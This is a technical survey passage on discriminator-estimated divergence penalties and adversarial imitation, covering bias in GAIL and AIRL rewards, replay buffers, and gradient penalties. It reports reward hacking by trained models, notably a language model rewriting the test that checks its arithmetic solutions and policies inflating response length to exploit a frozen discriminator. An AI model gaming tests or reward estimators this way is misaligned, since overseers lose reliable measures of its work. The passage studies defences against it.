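| GAIL-heuristic | $-\log(1+e^{d})$ | −0.31 | −0.69 | −1.31 | −2.13 |
| FAIRL | $d\,e^{-d}$ | −2.72 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

GAIL's reward is always positive, so every extra step adds to the total. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an expert that finishes its task in 50 steps, a perfect imitator receives 0.69 per step, for a discounted total of 27. A policy that never finishes and spends all its time in states with a ratio of 2.7 receives only 0.31 per step, but its total is 31, so it scores higher than the perfect imitator despite imitating badly.

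GAIL-heuristic has the reverse problem because its reward is always negative. If the expert's episodes never end, a perfect imitator's total is −69, while a policy that crashes on its first step, in a state with a ratio of 20, totals about −3. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, an imitation method from 2018, drew attention to this kind of bias. A better discriminator can't remove it, since the discriminator affects only the size of these rewards, not their sign.

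AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it also tends to favor ending episodes early. The average of $d$ over the policy's own visits is the KL divergence from the expert, which is never negative, so an exact discriminator gives an average reward of zero or less.

Chirra and colleagues' results fit this account. They averaged over 16 runs per task, with 10 demonstrations each. In simulated robot tasks with fixed 1,000-step episodes, AIRL did slightly better than GAIL. In small arcade games that could end early, AIRL and GAIL-heuristic did poorly, and the researchers think this is because mostly negative rewards encouraged the policies to end the game. The arcade games also differ from the robot tasks in other ways, so episode length may not explain the whole difference.

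Orsini and colleagues benchmarked these reward functions in 2021, in a large comparison of design choices in adversarial imitation learning. Chirra and colleagues report that their results for the existing methods follow the same trends.

#### The same bias in a penalty

AIRL's reward is the same as ORPO's when the KL penalty has a weight of 1 and there is no proxy reward. So in an environment where episodes can end, a policy trained with ORPO could reduce its total penalty by ending them sooner. ORPO's theory rules this out by assuming that episodes never end.

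A known remedy is to add an absorbing state, a dummy state that the policy enters when an episode ends and never leaves. If the reference policy's episodes last 200 steps and the optimized policy's last 50, with a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy spends 13% of its discounted time in the absorbing state and the optimized policy spends 61%. The KL divergence between them is 0.60 even if all the other states look alike. In that case, a discriminator trained only on the recorded steps would estimate a divergence of zero, because its training data doesn't show that one policy stops earlier.

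The policy drifts without being penalized, which resembles estimator exploitation. But the discriminator's estimate is correct for all the data it was given, so more training or a larger network would not help.

### A reward function found by automated search

Chirra and colleagues also searched for a better formula. A language model wrote new reward functions by combining existing ones, and the researchers trained a policy with each. They ranked the functions by how far the resulting policy's trajectories were from the expert's, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to be moved to turn it into the other. After about 200 candidates, the best was

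$$\frac12\,\text{sigmoid}(-d)\,\big[1+\tanh(-d)\big].$$

The function found by the search always lies between 0 and 1. In the arcade game used for the search, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the score by 12.5%. These figures are probably somewhat too high because of the optimizer's curse, as the function was the best of 200 candidates. But it also did better than all the older functions in the other arcade games, and it had the highest average score in the robot tasks, although AIRL had a slightly higher median.

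Chirra and colleagues offer an explanation based on noise. Most state-action pairs the policies visited had a density ratio between 1 and 2.7. A smaller number had ratios up to about 7.4, which the researchers associate with nearly random behavior. At a ratio of 7.4, GAIL's reward is still 18% of its value at a ratio of 1. The new function's reward falls to less than 1% of its value at a ratio of 1, so near-random behavior receives almost no reward. Simpler S-shaped functions with the same limits did worse, which suggests that the exact shape also matters.

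A bounded reward works for imitation because no other reward competes with it. States with ratios of 10 and of a million both earn about 0, while a state that matches the expert earns 0.25, so the policy still earns more by matching. If the same function were used as a penalty beside a task reward, a large enough proxy reward would outweigh it, as with any bounded penalty. The new function also doesn't correspond to any of the usual divergences, so guarantees such as the one by Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't apply.

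### How often to retrain, and on which data

The experiments with frozen models compare a model that is no longer trained with one that is, so they are good evidence for retraining but don't show how much is enough. A single gradient step per iteration was enough for GAIL's control tasks, but ORPO's discriminator needed far more training in the traffic task.

The right amount of discriminator training also depends on the data. When the set of demonstrations is fixed, more training makes the discriminator more likely to memorize them, as happened in the lifting task. More training is less risky for ORPO because it uses new reference batches in each iteration, although its discriminator can still overfit a single batch.

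#### Replay buffers

Many imitation learners train the discriminator on a replay buffer, which stores the policy's past experience, instead of on the latest batch alone. Singh and colleagues draw their negative examples from the buffer, and Xu and Denil draw their unlabeled data from it. Older samples should strictly be reweighted to represent the current policy, but both groups skip this step, and Xu and Denil report that they didn't need it.

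The buffer makes the penalty respond slowly to new drift, but it also discourages the policy from returning to a state it has just exploited. Suppose the buffer holds ten batches. In nine of them the policy stood on the ramp 1% of the time, as the reference does, and in the newest it stood there 50% of the time. The true density ratio is now 50, but the average share in the buffer is 5.9%, so even a perfect discriminator estimates a ratio of 5.9. The KL penalty is 1.8λ instead of 3.9λ. If the policy then goes back to 1%, the penalty stays at 1.8λ until the bad batch leaves the buffer.

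With an exact logit for the mixture, the shortfall is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the current policy's share of the buffer, because the mixture's density is at least $w\,\mu_\pi$ everywhere. This bound is 2.3 for a buffer of ten batches and 5.5 for one that holds all 250 iterations of a traffic run. The shortfall has no such bound if the discriminator was exact for an old policy and then frozen. A moderate buffer may be a reasonable compromise where a policy keeps cycling between exploited states, but it would make the problem worse where the policy drifts steadily in one direction.

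Swamy and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps old discriminators instead of old data. In each round, the policy trains on the average of all the rewards so far, so an error that only the newest discriminator makes has little influence, though averaging doesn't reduce an error that all of them share. Their procedure also returns the policy with the lowest validation error rather than the last one, which protects against stopping at a bad point in a cycle. The drawback is that each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which in the worst case takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

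#### Checking the states that score highest

Singh and colleagues used a more selective defense, asking a person to label chosen states. They first asked about the states where the classifier was least certain, a common choice when labels are hard to get, but this didn't work well. Asking about the state with the highest predicted success since the last question worked better. Between 25 and 75 such questions per task raised VICE's success rate on the mug task from 0% to 100%.

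Because of the optimizer's curse, overestimates are most likely in these states, which the policy is also optimized to reach. An engineer using ORPO could apply the same rule by reviewing the visited states with the highest altered reward, where the proxy reward is large and the estimated penalty is small. If the discriminator had failed to penalize a car parked on a clear ramp, that state would be near the top of the list.

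## Discriminator rewards for language, music and image models

Since 2025, several groups have applied adversarial imitation to generative models. The policy is a language or music model, and a discriminator compares its outputs with examples from people or from a stronger model. Retraining the discriminator usually stopped the exploit the researchers were watching. It is harder to tell whether the policy then found another exploit, because this requires a measure of drift that doesn't come from the discriminator.

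### The same discriminator, frozen and retrained

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., 2025) trains small open models (the students) to imitate GPT-5-Chat (the teacher), which provides text but no probabilities. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added output for a score. It takes the prompt and the full response, and learns to score the teacher's response above the student's. The student's reward is the score the discriminator gives its response.

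The main method trains the discriminator on every batch, and training stayed stable for thousands of steps. For comparison, the researchers trained a discriminator for two epochs on the outputs of a fixed student, froze it, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set.

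Wiliński and colleagues made the same comparison with a discriminator simple enough to inspect. Its eight inputs are a response's length, five topic proportions, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. It is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their products, so every feature has a visible weight. Supervised fine-tuning had already trained the policy to reproduce the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens.

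| | Frozen discriminator | Retrained discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Discriminator's AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Wins against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The AUC is the probability that the discriminator scores a random demonstration above a random response from the policy. Ranking by the true density ratio gives the highest possible AUC, which must be at least 0.5 because a random ranking gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.076 therefore shows that the frozen discriminator was badly wrong about this policy. The policy also got worse, winning less often than the 79.0% of comparisons it had won after fine-tuning alone.

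In the discriminator for adult users, the weights on the length terms alone add about 2.4 to the logit when a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens. This multiplies the estimated odds that the response is a demonstration by about ten, ignoring interactions between length and other features. The policy gained reward by moving to where the estimate was wrong, so this is estimator exploitation. Both runs also had an exact KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which didn't prevent it.

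Two further comparisons narrow down the cause. When the researchers removed length from the features, the frozen and retrained discriminators did about equally well, with win rates of 83.7% and 84.6%. When training started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, the frozen discriminator caused no comparable growth in length. The fine-tuned policy was already so close to the demonstrations that the AUC began at about 0.52, and the discriminator's weights held little information about the remaining differences. Similarly, noise makes up most of ORPO's penalty near the reference policy.

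Anyone running ORPO could compute the same AUC on new trajectories before each round of retraining. A value below 0.5 would show that the policy had moved to where the old discriminator was wrong, but a value above 0.5 wouldn't rule out smaller errors.

### What remains after retraining

Retraining reduced the length exploit without bringing the policy closer to the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues also tracked the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples that can detect differences beyond the averages of individual features. In the retrained run that started from the fine-tuned policy, the squared distance between the policy's samples and the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, while the AUC stayed near 0.5, meaning the discriminator could hardly distinguish the two. The squared distance also rose in the other two fine-tuned settings they tested.

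The discriminator's form allows this. The researchers prove that the best-fitting discriminator does no better than chance whenever the averages of the features, their squares and their products match, so a policy can change in any way that preserves those averages without affecting the reward. But not all of the drift was hidden in this way, since the distance in length grew fivefold. Each refit gave half of its weight to data from before training, which may have made the discriminator slow to respond to moderate lengthening.

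The drift may have been harmless, since a judge model gave the final policy a higher win rate than the fine-tuned one against the same opponent (85.8% vs. 79.0%). Wiliński and colleagues caution that the judge may simply be biased toward certain styles or lengths.

The students of Ye and colleagues also kept some of the extra length. With the retrained discriminator, all five wrote longer responses than the teacher on the main test set, by 13% to 33%. The researchers attribute this to their method preserving the length of the original models' responses. That explanation fits one of the other test sets, but on the main one, responses grew from 322 to 345 tokens before training to 372 to 439 after. The researchers also chose which saved version of each student to report partly by whether its response length was acceptable, so the reported lengths may understate how far the students drifted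 during training.

#### Discriminators that forget

A retrained discriminator can lose what it learned about earlier behavior. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student that shifts from made-up answers to unhelpful refusals. The latest batch then contains almost no made-up answers, so the discriminator gets little training on them, and the student may later start making up answers again.

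Their remedy fills half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, while the student still learns only from its newest responses. In tests with the same teacher data as Ye and colleagues, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below chance six times when it trained only on fresh data and once when it trained on mixed batches. An exact discriminator can't fall below chance, so each dip means the student had moved to where the estimate was wrong. Judge models preferred the students whose discriminators trained on mixed batches, but by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

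Mixing in answers from earlier students biases the reward toward the past. In the paper's example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time, so the correct reward gap between A and the alternative is 2.77. If earlier students gave A half the time, the mixed batch reduces the gap to 2.01. Because the current student supplies half of the negative examples, the bound for replay buffers limits the shortfall in the log density ratio to ln 2, or 0.69. The paper also proves that mixing lowers the total error if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds, but an engineer would need to know whether that condition holds in practice.

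Both distillation studies train the student with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which changes how these errors affect training. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt, here eight, and rewards each by how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's average. An error that adds the same amount to all eight scores cancels, and so does one that shrinks them all by the same factor. But if the eight responses are equally good, their scores differ only by noise, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that noise as large as real differences in quality would be. ORPO's division has the same effect near the reference policy.

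### A realism reward beside a task reward

In the studies so far, the discriminator supplies the whole reward apart from a small KL penalty. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade et al., 2025) uses a discriminator to restrain a separate reward, so its setup is much more like ORPO's. The policy plays chords to a live melody and must choose each chord before the notes it will accompany are played. The task reward comes from networks trained to score how well chords fit a melody. Policies trained on that reward tend to repeat a few safe chords.

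The researchers added a discriminator that takes the chord sequence without the melody and estimates the probability $D$ that the chords come from a collection of real songs. The policy receives an extra reward of $-\log(1-D)$, which is added with equal weight to the task reward and to penalties for broken rules such as invalid output, long silences and too much repetition.

#### An adaptive schedule

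During the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains once every five updates. After that, it trains only when the realism reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0. The reasoning is that a discriminator far ahead of the policy gives no useful signal, and one that changes constantly makes the reward unstable. In a run of 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained 40 times during the first 200 and 27 times during the remaining 800, so it was frozen for about 97% of the later updates.

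The threshold has a meaning that the paper doesn't discuss. Let $m$ be a half-and-half mixture of the policy's outputs and the real songs. With an exact discriminator, the policy's average realism reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log(1-D)\big]=\ln 2-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,m),$$

which can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. An average above 1.0 therefore means that the discriminator is rating the policy's chords as more realistic than they are. The second phase waits for the estimate to become too favorable before correcting it, and this happened 27 times.

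These corrections don't prove that the policy exploited the discriminator, because genuine improvement in the policy also makes the discriminator outdated. Suppose half of the real songs use some chord, but only 10% of the policy's sequences did when the discriminator was last trained. If the policy now uses the chord in half of its sequences, it matches the real songs perfectly, and the outdated discriminator gives it an average reward of 1.12.

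#### Results and ablations

The researchers measured harmony as the share of time in which the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity as the effective number of distinct chord sequences:

| | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |
| Policy before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Task reward without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Task reward with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |

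The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. The difference in diversity held across three random seeds and was even larger with GRPO than with PPO. The diversity score relies on one of the networks that supply the task reward, but not on the discriminator, so the policy couldn't have raised it just by exploiting the discriminator.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system. They gave it higher ratings for adaptation speed and sense of control than they gave an older system without a discriminator. The older system had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied output, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

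Doubling the weight of the realism reward didn't increase diversity further, and it lowered harmony to 0.456. The researchers conclude that the policy then optimizes for the discriminator's score at the expense of fitting the melody. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords also worsened the results, with a diversity of 23.5 and a harmony of 0.467. They suspect that the discriminator memorized which chords went with which melody.

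The restraint failed when they removed the rule penalties. The policy began to produce invalid music notation, for instance by breaking the pattern in which the start of a chord comes before its continuation. A discriminator should detect this easily because no real song does it, but detection may not have been enough. A sequence that is certainly fake gets a realism reward of 0, compared with 0.69 for a perfect match, so a larger gain in task reward would outweigh the loss. The discriminator may also have rated the invalid sequences too highly while the average stayed below the threshold for retraining. The paper doesn't give the discriminator's scores for this run, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output solved the problem.

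### Multiplying the two rewards

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of a bounded penalty by multiplying the discriminator's score by the result of an automatic check. An output that fails the check gets zero reward, and one that passes gets the discriminator's probability that it is a demonstration.

They tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The model can cheat by rewriting the test. When passing the test was the only reward, it cheated in more than 96% of cases. An exact KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model didn't help at either of the weights they tried, the larger of which was 0.01. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles truly solved rose from 20% to 60%.

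Adding the two rewards can favor cheating even when the discriminator always detects it. Suppose the discriminator gives cheating a 0 and honest attempts a 0.5, and 20% of honest attempts succeed. If the rewards are added, cheating earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.7 on average. If they are multiplied, cheating earns 0 and an honest attempt earns 0.1 on average. In the experiment, adding the rewards worked much worse than multiplying them on these puzzles. It made little difference in a second task, fixing bugs in programs, where the two rewards conflicted less.

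Multiplication also limits which reward formula can be used. If the reward were the logit, its average would be zero or less, as in AIRL, so a model would do better by failing the check. The plain probability avoids this because it is always positive.

#### A burst of cheating

Cheating briefly became more common around step 30 of training, then fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once many outputs cheated, the discriminator learned to associate cheating with the model. A retrained discriminator is expected to correct itself in this way. The researchers could observe the correction because they also ran every solution against the original test, which doesn't depend on the discriminator.

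The model ended up cheating less than an exact density ratio would predict. The researchers left cheating in 10% of the demonstrations, but by the end it made up only about 2% of the model's passing outputs. If all the demonstrations pass the check, an exact discriminator that distinguished outputs only by whether they cheat would give cheating a reward of about 0.86 and honest solutions about 0.48. Training would then push the model to cheat more, until it matched the demonstrations' 10%.

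The discriminator's training data may explain the difference. Half of it came from recent outputs and half from a random sample of all passing outputs so far, which would still have included the burst of cheating. The model may also have rewritten the test differently from the demonstrations, in details that the discriminator detected. In either case, the discriminator's estimate was inexact, and the error happened to help.

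#### An exploit that kept moving

In a third task, the model wrote stories, and a judge model compared them with stories by people. When the discriminator received the full text, it relied heavily on length. The model's response length then swung widely during training, and the reward from the judge stayed lower. Retraining removed each exploit but created the next one, which resembles the two-state example, where the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other without settling.

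The swings became much smaller when the discriminator received a short description of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another model. To check for drift beyond the single feature that had caused trouble, the researchers had a different model label stories by 15 features, such as genre and pacing, that they hadn't used in training. The stories were closer to human ones than those of a model trained on the judge's reward alone. More than half of that model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. The check could still miss an exploit outside these 15 features.

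#### When to stop training the discriminator

Damani and colleagues also use an adaptive schedule, training the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. As in the music study, this pauses the discriminator when it is ahead of the policy. Liu and colleagues found the opposite problem in ORPO, where the discriminator had too little training.

If a strong discriminator gives every output a probability near zero, a model whose reward is multiplied by that probability has almost nothing to learn from. ORPO's penalty, by contrast, keeps growing with the estimated distance up to the clipping limit.

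This kind of schedule could be dangerous for a penalty like ORPO's, because both versions of the schedule base the decision to retrain on an average over a whole batch. If the policy enters an underpenalized state in 2% of its steps and earns a large proxy reward there, the average barely changes and the discriminator stays frozen. To save computation this way, an engineer could base the decision on the highest-scoring outputs instead.

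### Changing the labels

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train language models to reason by rewarding them with a discriminator's logit. They warn that one discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator undertrained, and that its noisy reward is then open to exploitation. They take three precautions:

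- The discriminator trains on a buffer of the 50 most recent batches.
- It takes three training steps for every policy update, after 250 steps of training on its own.
- The reward for each token is clipped to a fixed range.

Their experiments tested only the clipping. A small model solved between 52% and 58% of school mathematics problems with limits from 1 to 10 and with no limit, and there was no clear trend. It solved 58% with no limit, as many as with any other setting. Clipping therefore seems unnecessary once the other precautions are in place, but the experiments don't show how much the buffer or the extra training steps contribute.

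How the researchers labeled the data mattered far more. With the usual labels, expert or policy, the discriminator's reward had only a 0.18 correlation with answer correctness, and the model solved 31% of the problems. When the researchers counted a policy's reasoning as a positive example if it reached the same answer as the expert's, the correlation rose to 0.47 and the model solved 56%. Adding expert solutions with deliberate errors as negative examples raised the correlation to 0.54 and made the reward depend less on formatting.

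This remedy doesn't work for a divergence penalty, because once some of the policy's outputs count as positive, the logit no longer estimates the density ratio between policy and expert. It estimates something closer to correctness, which is useful as a task reward but doesn't measure drift.

#### A reward that rises without better answers

The discriminator can score every token of a response, every fifteenth token, or only the last. Scoring only the last token usually worked best. One model solved 85.8% of the mathematics problems when trained this way, 70.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 38.4% when the discriminator scored every token. On a harder set of science questions, the learned reward sometimes rose during training without a lasting gain in correct answers.

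Fanconi and colleagues blame noise from misclassified tokens for the rise in reward without better answers, although exploitation would produce the same pattern. Another of their results supports their explanation. When they drew 16 answers per problem from the model that solved 38.4%, choosing the one with the highest learned reward raised the share of correct answers to 55.7%. The discriminator could therefore still tell good answers from bad ones, even though training on its reward had gone badly. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the discriminator, the highest-scoring answers should have been among the worst affected.

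The researchers reported the version of each model with the best validation accuracy. This is sensible for building a good model, but it hides exploitation that develops late in training, as selecting by response length did in the distillation study.

### Images and diffusion samplers

Adversarial training began with images, and Ma and colleagues note that image generators also used buffers of old samples for stability. Because text consists of discrete tokens, a language model receives only a score for the text it wrote. An image is a continuous function of the generator's weights, so training can follow the discriminator's gradient through the pixels. That gradient includes the directions in which the discriminator is wrong, so an image generator may find small flaws that trial and error would miss.

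A diffusion sampler makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. It can be treated as a policy in which each step is an action. In many samplers, a step draws from a normal distribution whose mean a network computes. The KL divergence between two such samplers' steps then has an exact formula. If both start from the same kind of noise, adding up the steps gives an upper bound on the divergence between their finished images:

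$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{images})\;\le\;\sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{step }t)\big].$$

The bound holds because the finished image is only one part of the sequence of steps, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence. Apart from sampling noise, a penalty on the steps therefore can't underestimate how far the images have drifted. It may overestimate the drift, since two samplers can produce the same images through different intermediate steps.

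This formula doesn't help when the reference is a collection of photographs. Inverse reinforcement learning for a diffusion sampler then has to learn the reward by comparing the photographs with the sampler's images, and the sampler can exploit errors in that reward, just as a language model can. A designer who has both the photographs and a trusted sampler could use the learned reward to improve the images and the exact penalty to limit how far the sampler moves. The weight of that penalty would still matter, since the exact KL penalty in the length experiment was weighted too lightly to stop the responses from getting longer.

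## Gradient penalties and other limits on the discriminator

Some defenses limit the functions a discriminator can learn, rather than changing its training data as retraining, replay buffers and human review do. They usually limit the function's slope, the rate at which its output changes as its input changes. Without this limit, the estimated penalty can have a deep, narrow dip between the states the discriminator was trained on, and optimization could push the policy into that dip.

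### What a slope limit guarantees

A function is $k$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $k$ times the distance between two inputs. For a differentiable function, this means that the length of its gradient never exceeds $k$. Suppose the discriminator's logit $\hat d$ has a slope of at most $k$, and the true log density ratio $L$ has a slope of at most $K$. Let $x$ be a state the discriminator hasn't seen and $x_0$ the nearest state it has seen. Going from $x$ to $x_0$ and back gives

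$$|\hat d(x)-L(x)|\;\le\;|\hat d(x)-\hat d(x_0)|+|\hat d(x_0)-L(x_0)|+|L(x_0)-L(x)|\;\le\;|\hat d(x_0)-L(x_0)|+(k+K)\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert.$$

The error at the unseen state is at most the error at the nearest seen state, plus the distance times the sum of the slopes. If the error at the seen state is 0.2, the distance is 0.5 and both slopes are at most 1, the KL penalty at the unseen state is too low by at most 1.2λ. If the discriminator's slope could reach 20 instead, the bound would be 10.7λ. With the chi-squared penalty, an error of 1.2 in the logit makes the estimated ratio wrong by a factor of up to 3.3.

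An engineer can choose the discriminator's slope limit $k$ but not $K$. A low $k$ rules out false dips, but the true ratio can still rise steeply while the estimate stays flat. For example, the density ratio is 0.51 when the car stands in a queue and 450 when it stands on a clear ramp, so the log ratios differ by 6.8. If the two situations are 1 apart in the discriminator's input space, a slope limit of 1 lets their logits differ by at most 1. This distance depends on the inputs' units, so rescaling an input changes how strict the limit is.

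The guarantee matters less for ORPO than for a method with a frozen discriminator, because ORPO computes penalties only for states on which its discriminator has just trained. A slope limit could still help by making it harder for the discriminator to memorize individual states in a batch.

### Three ways to limit the slope

Gradient penalties come from research on image generators. A Wasserstein GAN trains a critic to give real images a higher average output than generated ones. If the critic is 1-Lipschitz, the largest possible gap between the averages equals the Wasserstein distance. The first version enforced the limit by clipping every weight in the network to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushed critics toward overly simple functions, and that weight decay, which penalizes large weights, caused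 similar problems. They added a gradient penalty to the critic's loss instead. Applied to ORPO's logit, it is

$$\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla\hat d(\hat x)\rVert-1\big)^2\Big],\qquad \hat x=\epsilon\,x_{\text{ref}}+(1-\epsilon)\,x_\pi,$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ and $x_\pi$ are samples from the two policies, $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the weight $\rho$ is usually 10. The penalty applies at random points on straight lines between the samples. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs both with this method and with an ordinary GAN. At a moderate quality threshold, 147 succeeded only with the gradient penalty and none succeeded only without it.

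The R1 penalty, which dates from 2018, pushes the slope toward 0 instead of 1:

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\lVert\nabla\hat d(x)\rVert^2\Big].$$

The R1 gradient penalty applies only at the real samples, which for ORPO would be samples from the reference policy. R2 uses the same formula at the generated samples, which would come from the optimized policy.

Spectral normalization limits the weights directly. It divides each layer's weight matrix $W$ by its largest singular value $\sigma(W)$, the most that the matrix can stretch any input:

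$$\bar W=\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}.$$

A normalized layer then can't enlarge the difference between two inputs. Common activation functions can't either, so a network built from the two is 1-Lipschitz at every possible input, apart from small errors in computing $\sigma(W)$. Multiplying the output by $k$ changes the Lipschitz limit to $k$.

#### Pushing the slope up as well as down

The two-sided penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues also penalizes slopes below 1, which makes it a poor fit for a density ratio. When training starts from a copy of the reference policy, the correct logit is 0 everywhere, but a flat logit incurs a penalty of 10. If the input is a single feature with a standard normal distribution, giving the logit a slope of 1 raises the logistic loss only from 1.39 to 1.61 and removes the whole penalty. The discriminator therefore learns a slope of nearly 1 between two identical policies,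 and the policy gets a reward for moving in an arbitrary direction.

*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) proposes a one-sided version, which replaces the squared term with $\max(0,\lVert\nabla\hat d\rVert-1)^2$ and penalizes only slopes above 1. It reports more stable training and less sensitivity to the weight $\rho$.

#### Limiting the logit or the probability

The effect of a gradient penalty also depends on which output it applies to. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) limits the slope of the discriminator's probability $P$. The slope of the logit is the slope of $P$ divided by $P(1-P)$, so a limit of 1 on the slope of $P$ allows a logit slope of 4 at $P=0.5$ and 101 at $P=0.99$. The resulting limit on the logit's slope is weakest where the estimated ratio is extreme, which is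 where a divergence penalty matters most. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) applies its gradient penalty to the logit, which avoids this problem.

### Between the samples and beyond them

The bound on the error at an unseen state assumes that the slope limit holds everywhere between that state and the nearest seen one. Spectral normalization ensures this, but a gradient penalty doesn't. Gulrajani and colleagues call enforcing the limit everywhere intractable, so they apply the penalty only along lines between samples. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that this leaves large parts of the input space unchecked. Even on those lines, the penalty discourages steep slopes but doesn't rule them out. In the experiments in Kwon, Kim and colleagues' *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021), standard methods failed to enforce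 the limit.

Penalizing the discriminator's gradient along lines between the two sets of samples suits imitation better than ORPO. An imitation policy moves toward the expert, so its path lies roughly between its own samples and the expert's. Blondé and colleagues think the lines worked best in their experiments because they create a smooth path of rising rewards from the policy to the expert. Under ORPO, the proxy reward draws the policy away from the reference. If the reference's samples lie around 0, the policy's lie around 2 and the proxy reward favors 3, the penalty limits the slope between 0 and 2 but not between 2 and 3, where the policy is heading.

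Blondé and colleagues also tried applying the penalty at random points around the expert's samples or around the policy's own. Points around the policy's samples would cover some of the states an ORPO policy is about to enter. For imitation, both alternatives did worse than penalizing along the lines in all but the easiest task. The random displacements were large enough that the two alternatives covered almost the same region, so the comparison is weak evidence about which location would be best for ORPO.

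### What the limit costs

A slope limit can cause an error in the estimated log ratio. If the reference and optimized policies are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 5, the true log ratio is $5x-12.5$. With a slope limit of 1, the best logit is $x-2.5$. Both cross zero at 2.5, but at the optimized policy's mean the true log ratio is 12.5 and the logit is only 2.5.

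| Distance between the means | True KL | Estimated KL with a slope limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 |

The estimate keeps rising with distance. Unlike an unrestricted logit, it also doesn't depend on how long training lasted when the samples don't overlap. But it grows only linearly with distance, while the true divergence grows quadratically.

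This can leave the penalty too weak to stop a policy from drifting. Suppose the proxy reward rises by 2 for every unit of $x$, the KL penalty has a weight of 1, and the policy can shift its mean. With an exact discriminator, the slope of the penalty equals the distance between the means, so the policy stops at a distance of 2, with a true score of 2. With the slope limit, the penalty's slope never exceeds 1. The proxy reward's slope is larger at every distance, so the policy drifts without end. At a distance of 5, its estimated score is 7.5 and its true score is −2.5.

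The defense itself causes this exploitation of the estimator, and retraining can't correct it because the discriminator is already the best that the limit allows. Raising λ to 3 would stop the policy at a distance of 0.67, but the correct slope there is below 1, so the limit has no effect. No value of λ makes the policy stop at a distance greater than 1. A higher slope limit would allow more drift before the exploitation begins, but it would also permit deeper false dips.

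#### A different quantity

A discriminator with a slope limit no longer estimates the density ratio, so guarantees about chi-squared don't apply. For the two distributions with means 5 apart, the true chi-squared divergence is about 72 billion, but ORPO's formula gives 19 when it uses the limited logit. If the proxy reward is $x$ itself and its correlation with the true reward is 0.8, inserting 19 into the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues would appear to guarantee that the true reward rises by 3 standard deviations. With the true divergence, the theorem guarantees no rise. The appendix's check would catch this error, since a proxy gain of 5 standard deviations requires a chi-squared of at least 25.

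A Wasserstein critic has its own guarantee. If the true reward has a slope of at most $M$, moving from the reference policy to the optimized one changes the average true reward by at most $M$ times the Wasserstein distance, which is 5 in this example. But many true rewards aren't smooth. A car that stops just short of another can be in almost the same position as one that hits it, with very different consequences.

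### Evidence from off-policy imitation

The studies that tested these limits on policies measured return, realism or closeness to a demonstration. None tracked the gap between the estimated and true divergence during training, so they can't show directly whether a slope limit prevents a policy from exploiting the discriminator.

Blondé and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a slope limit can be essential for training. They trained simulated robots with an off-policy version of GAIL that learns from a replay buffer. Each task had at most 10 demonstrations of about 50 steps, and each result comes from five base seeds. Without a gradient penalty, the policies earned almost no reward. Spectral normalization alone helped slightly. Adding random noise to the labels of the expert's samples helped more, but the policies stayed far below the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came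 close to the expert's performance.

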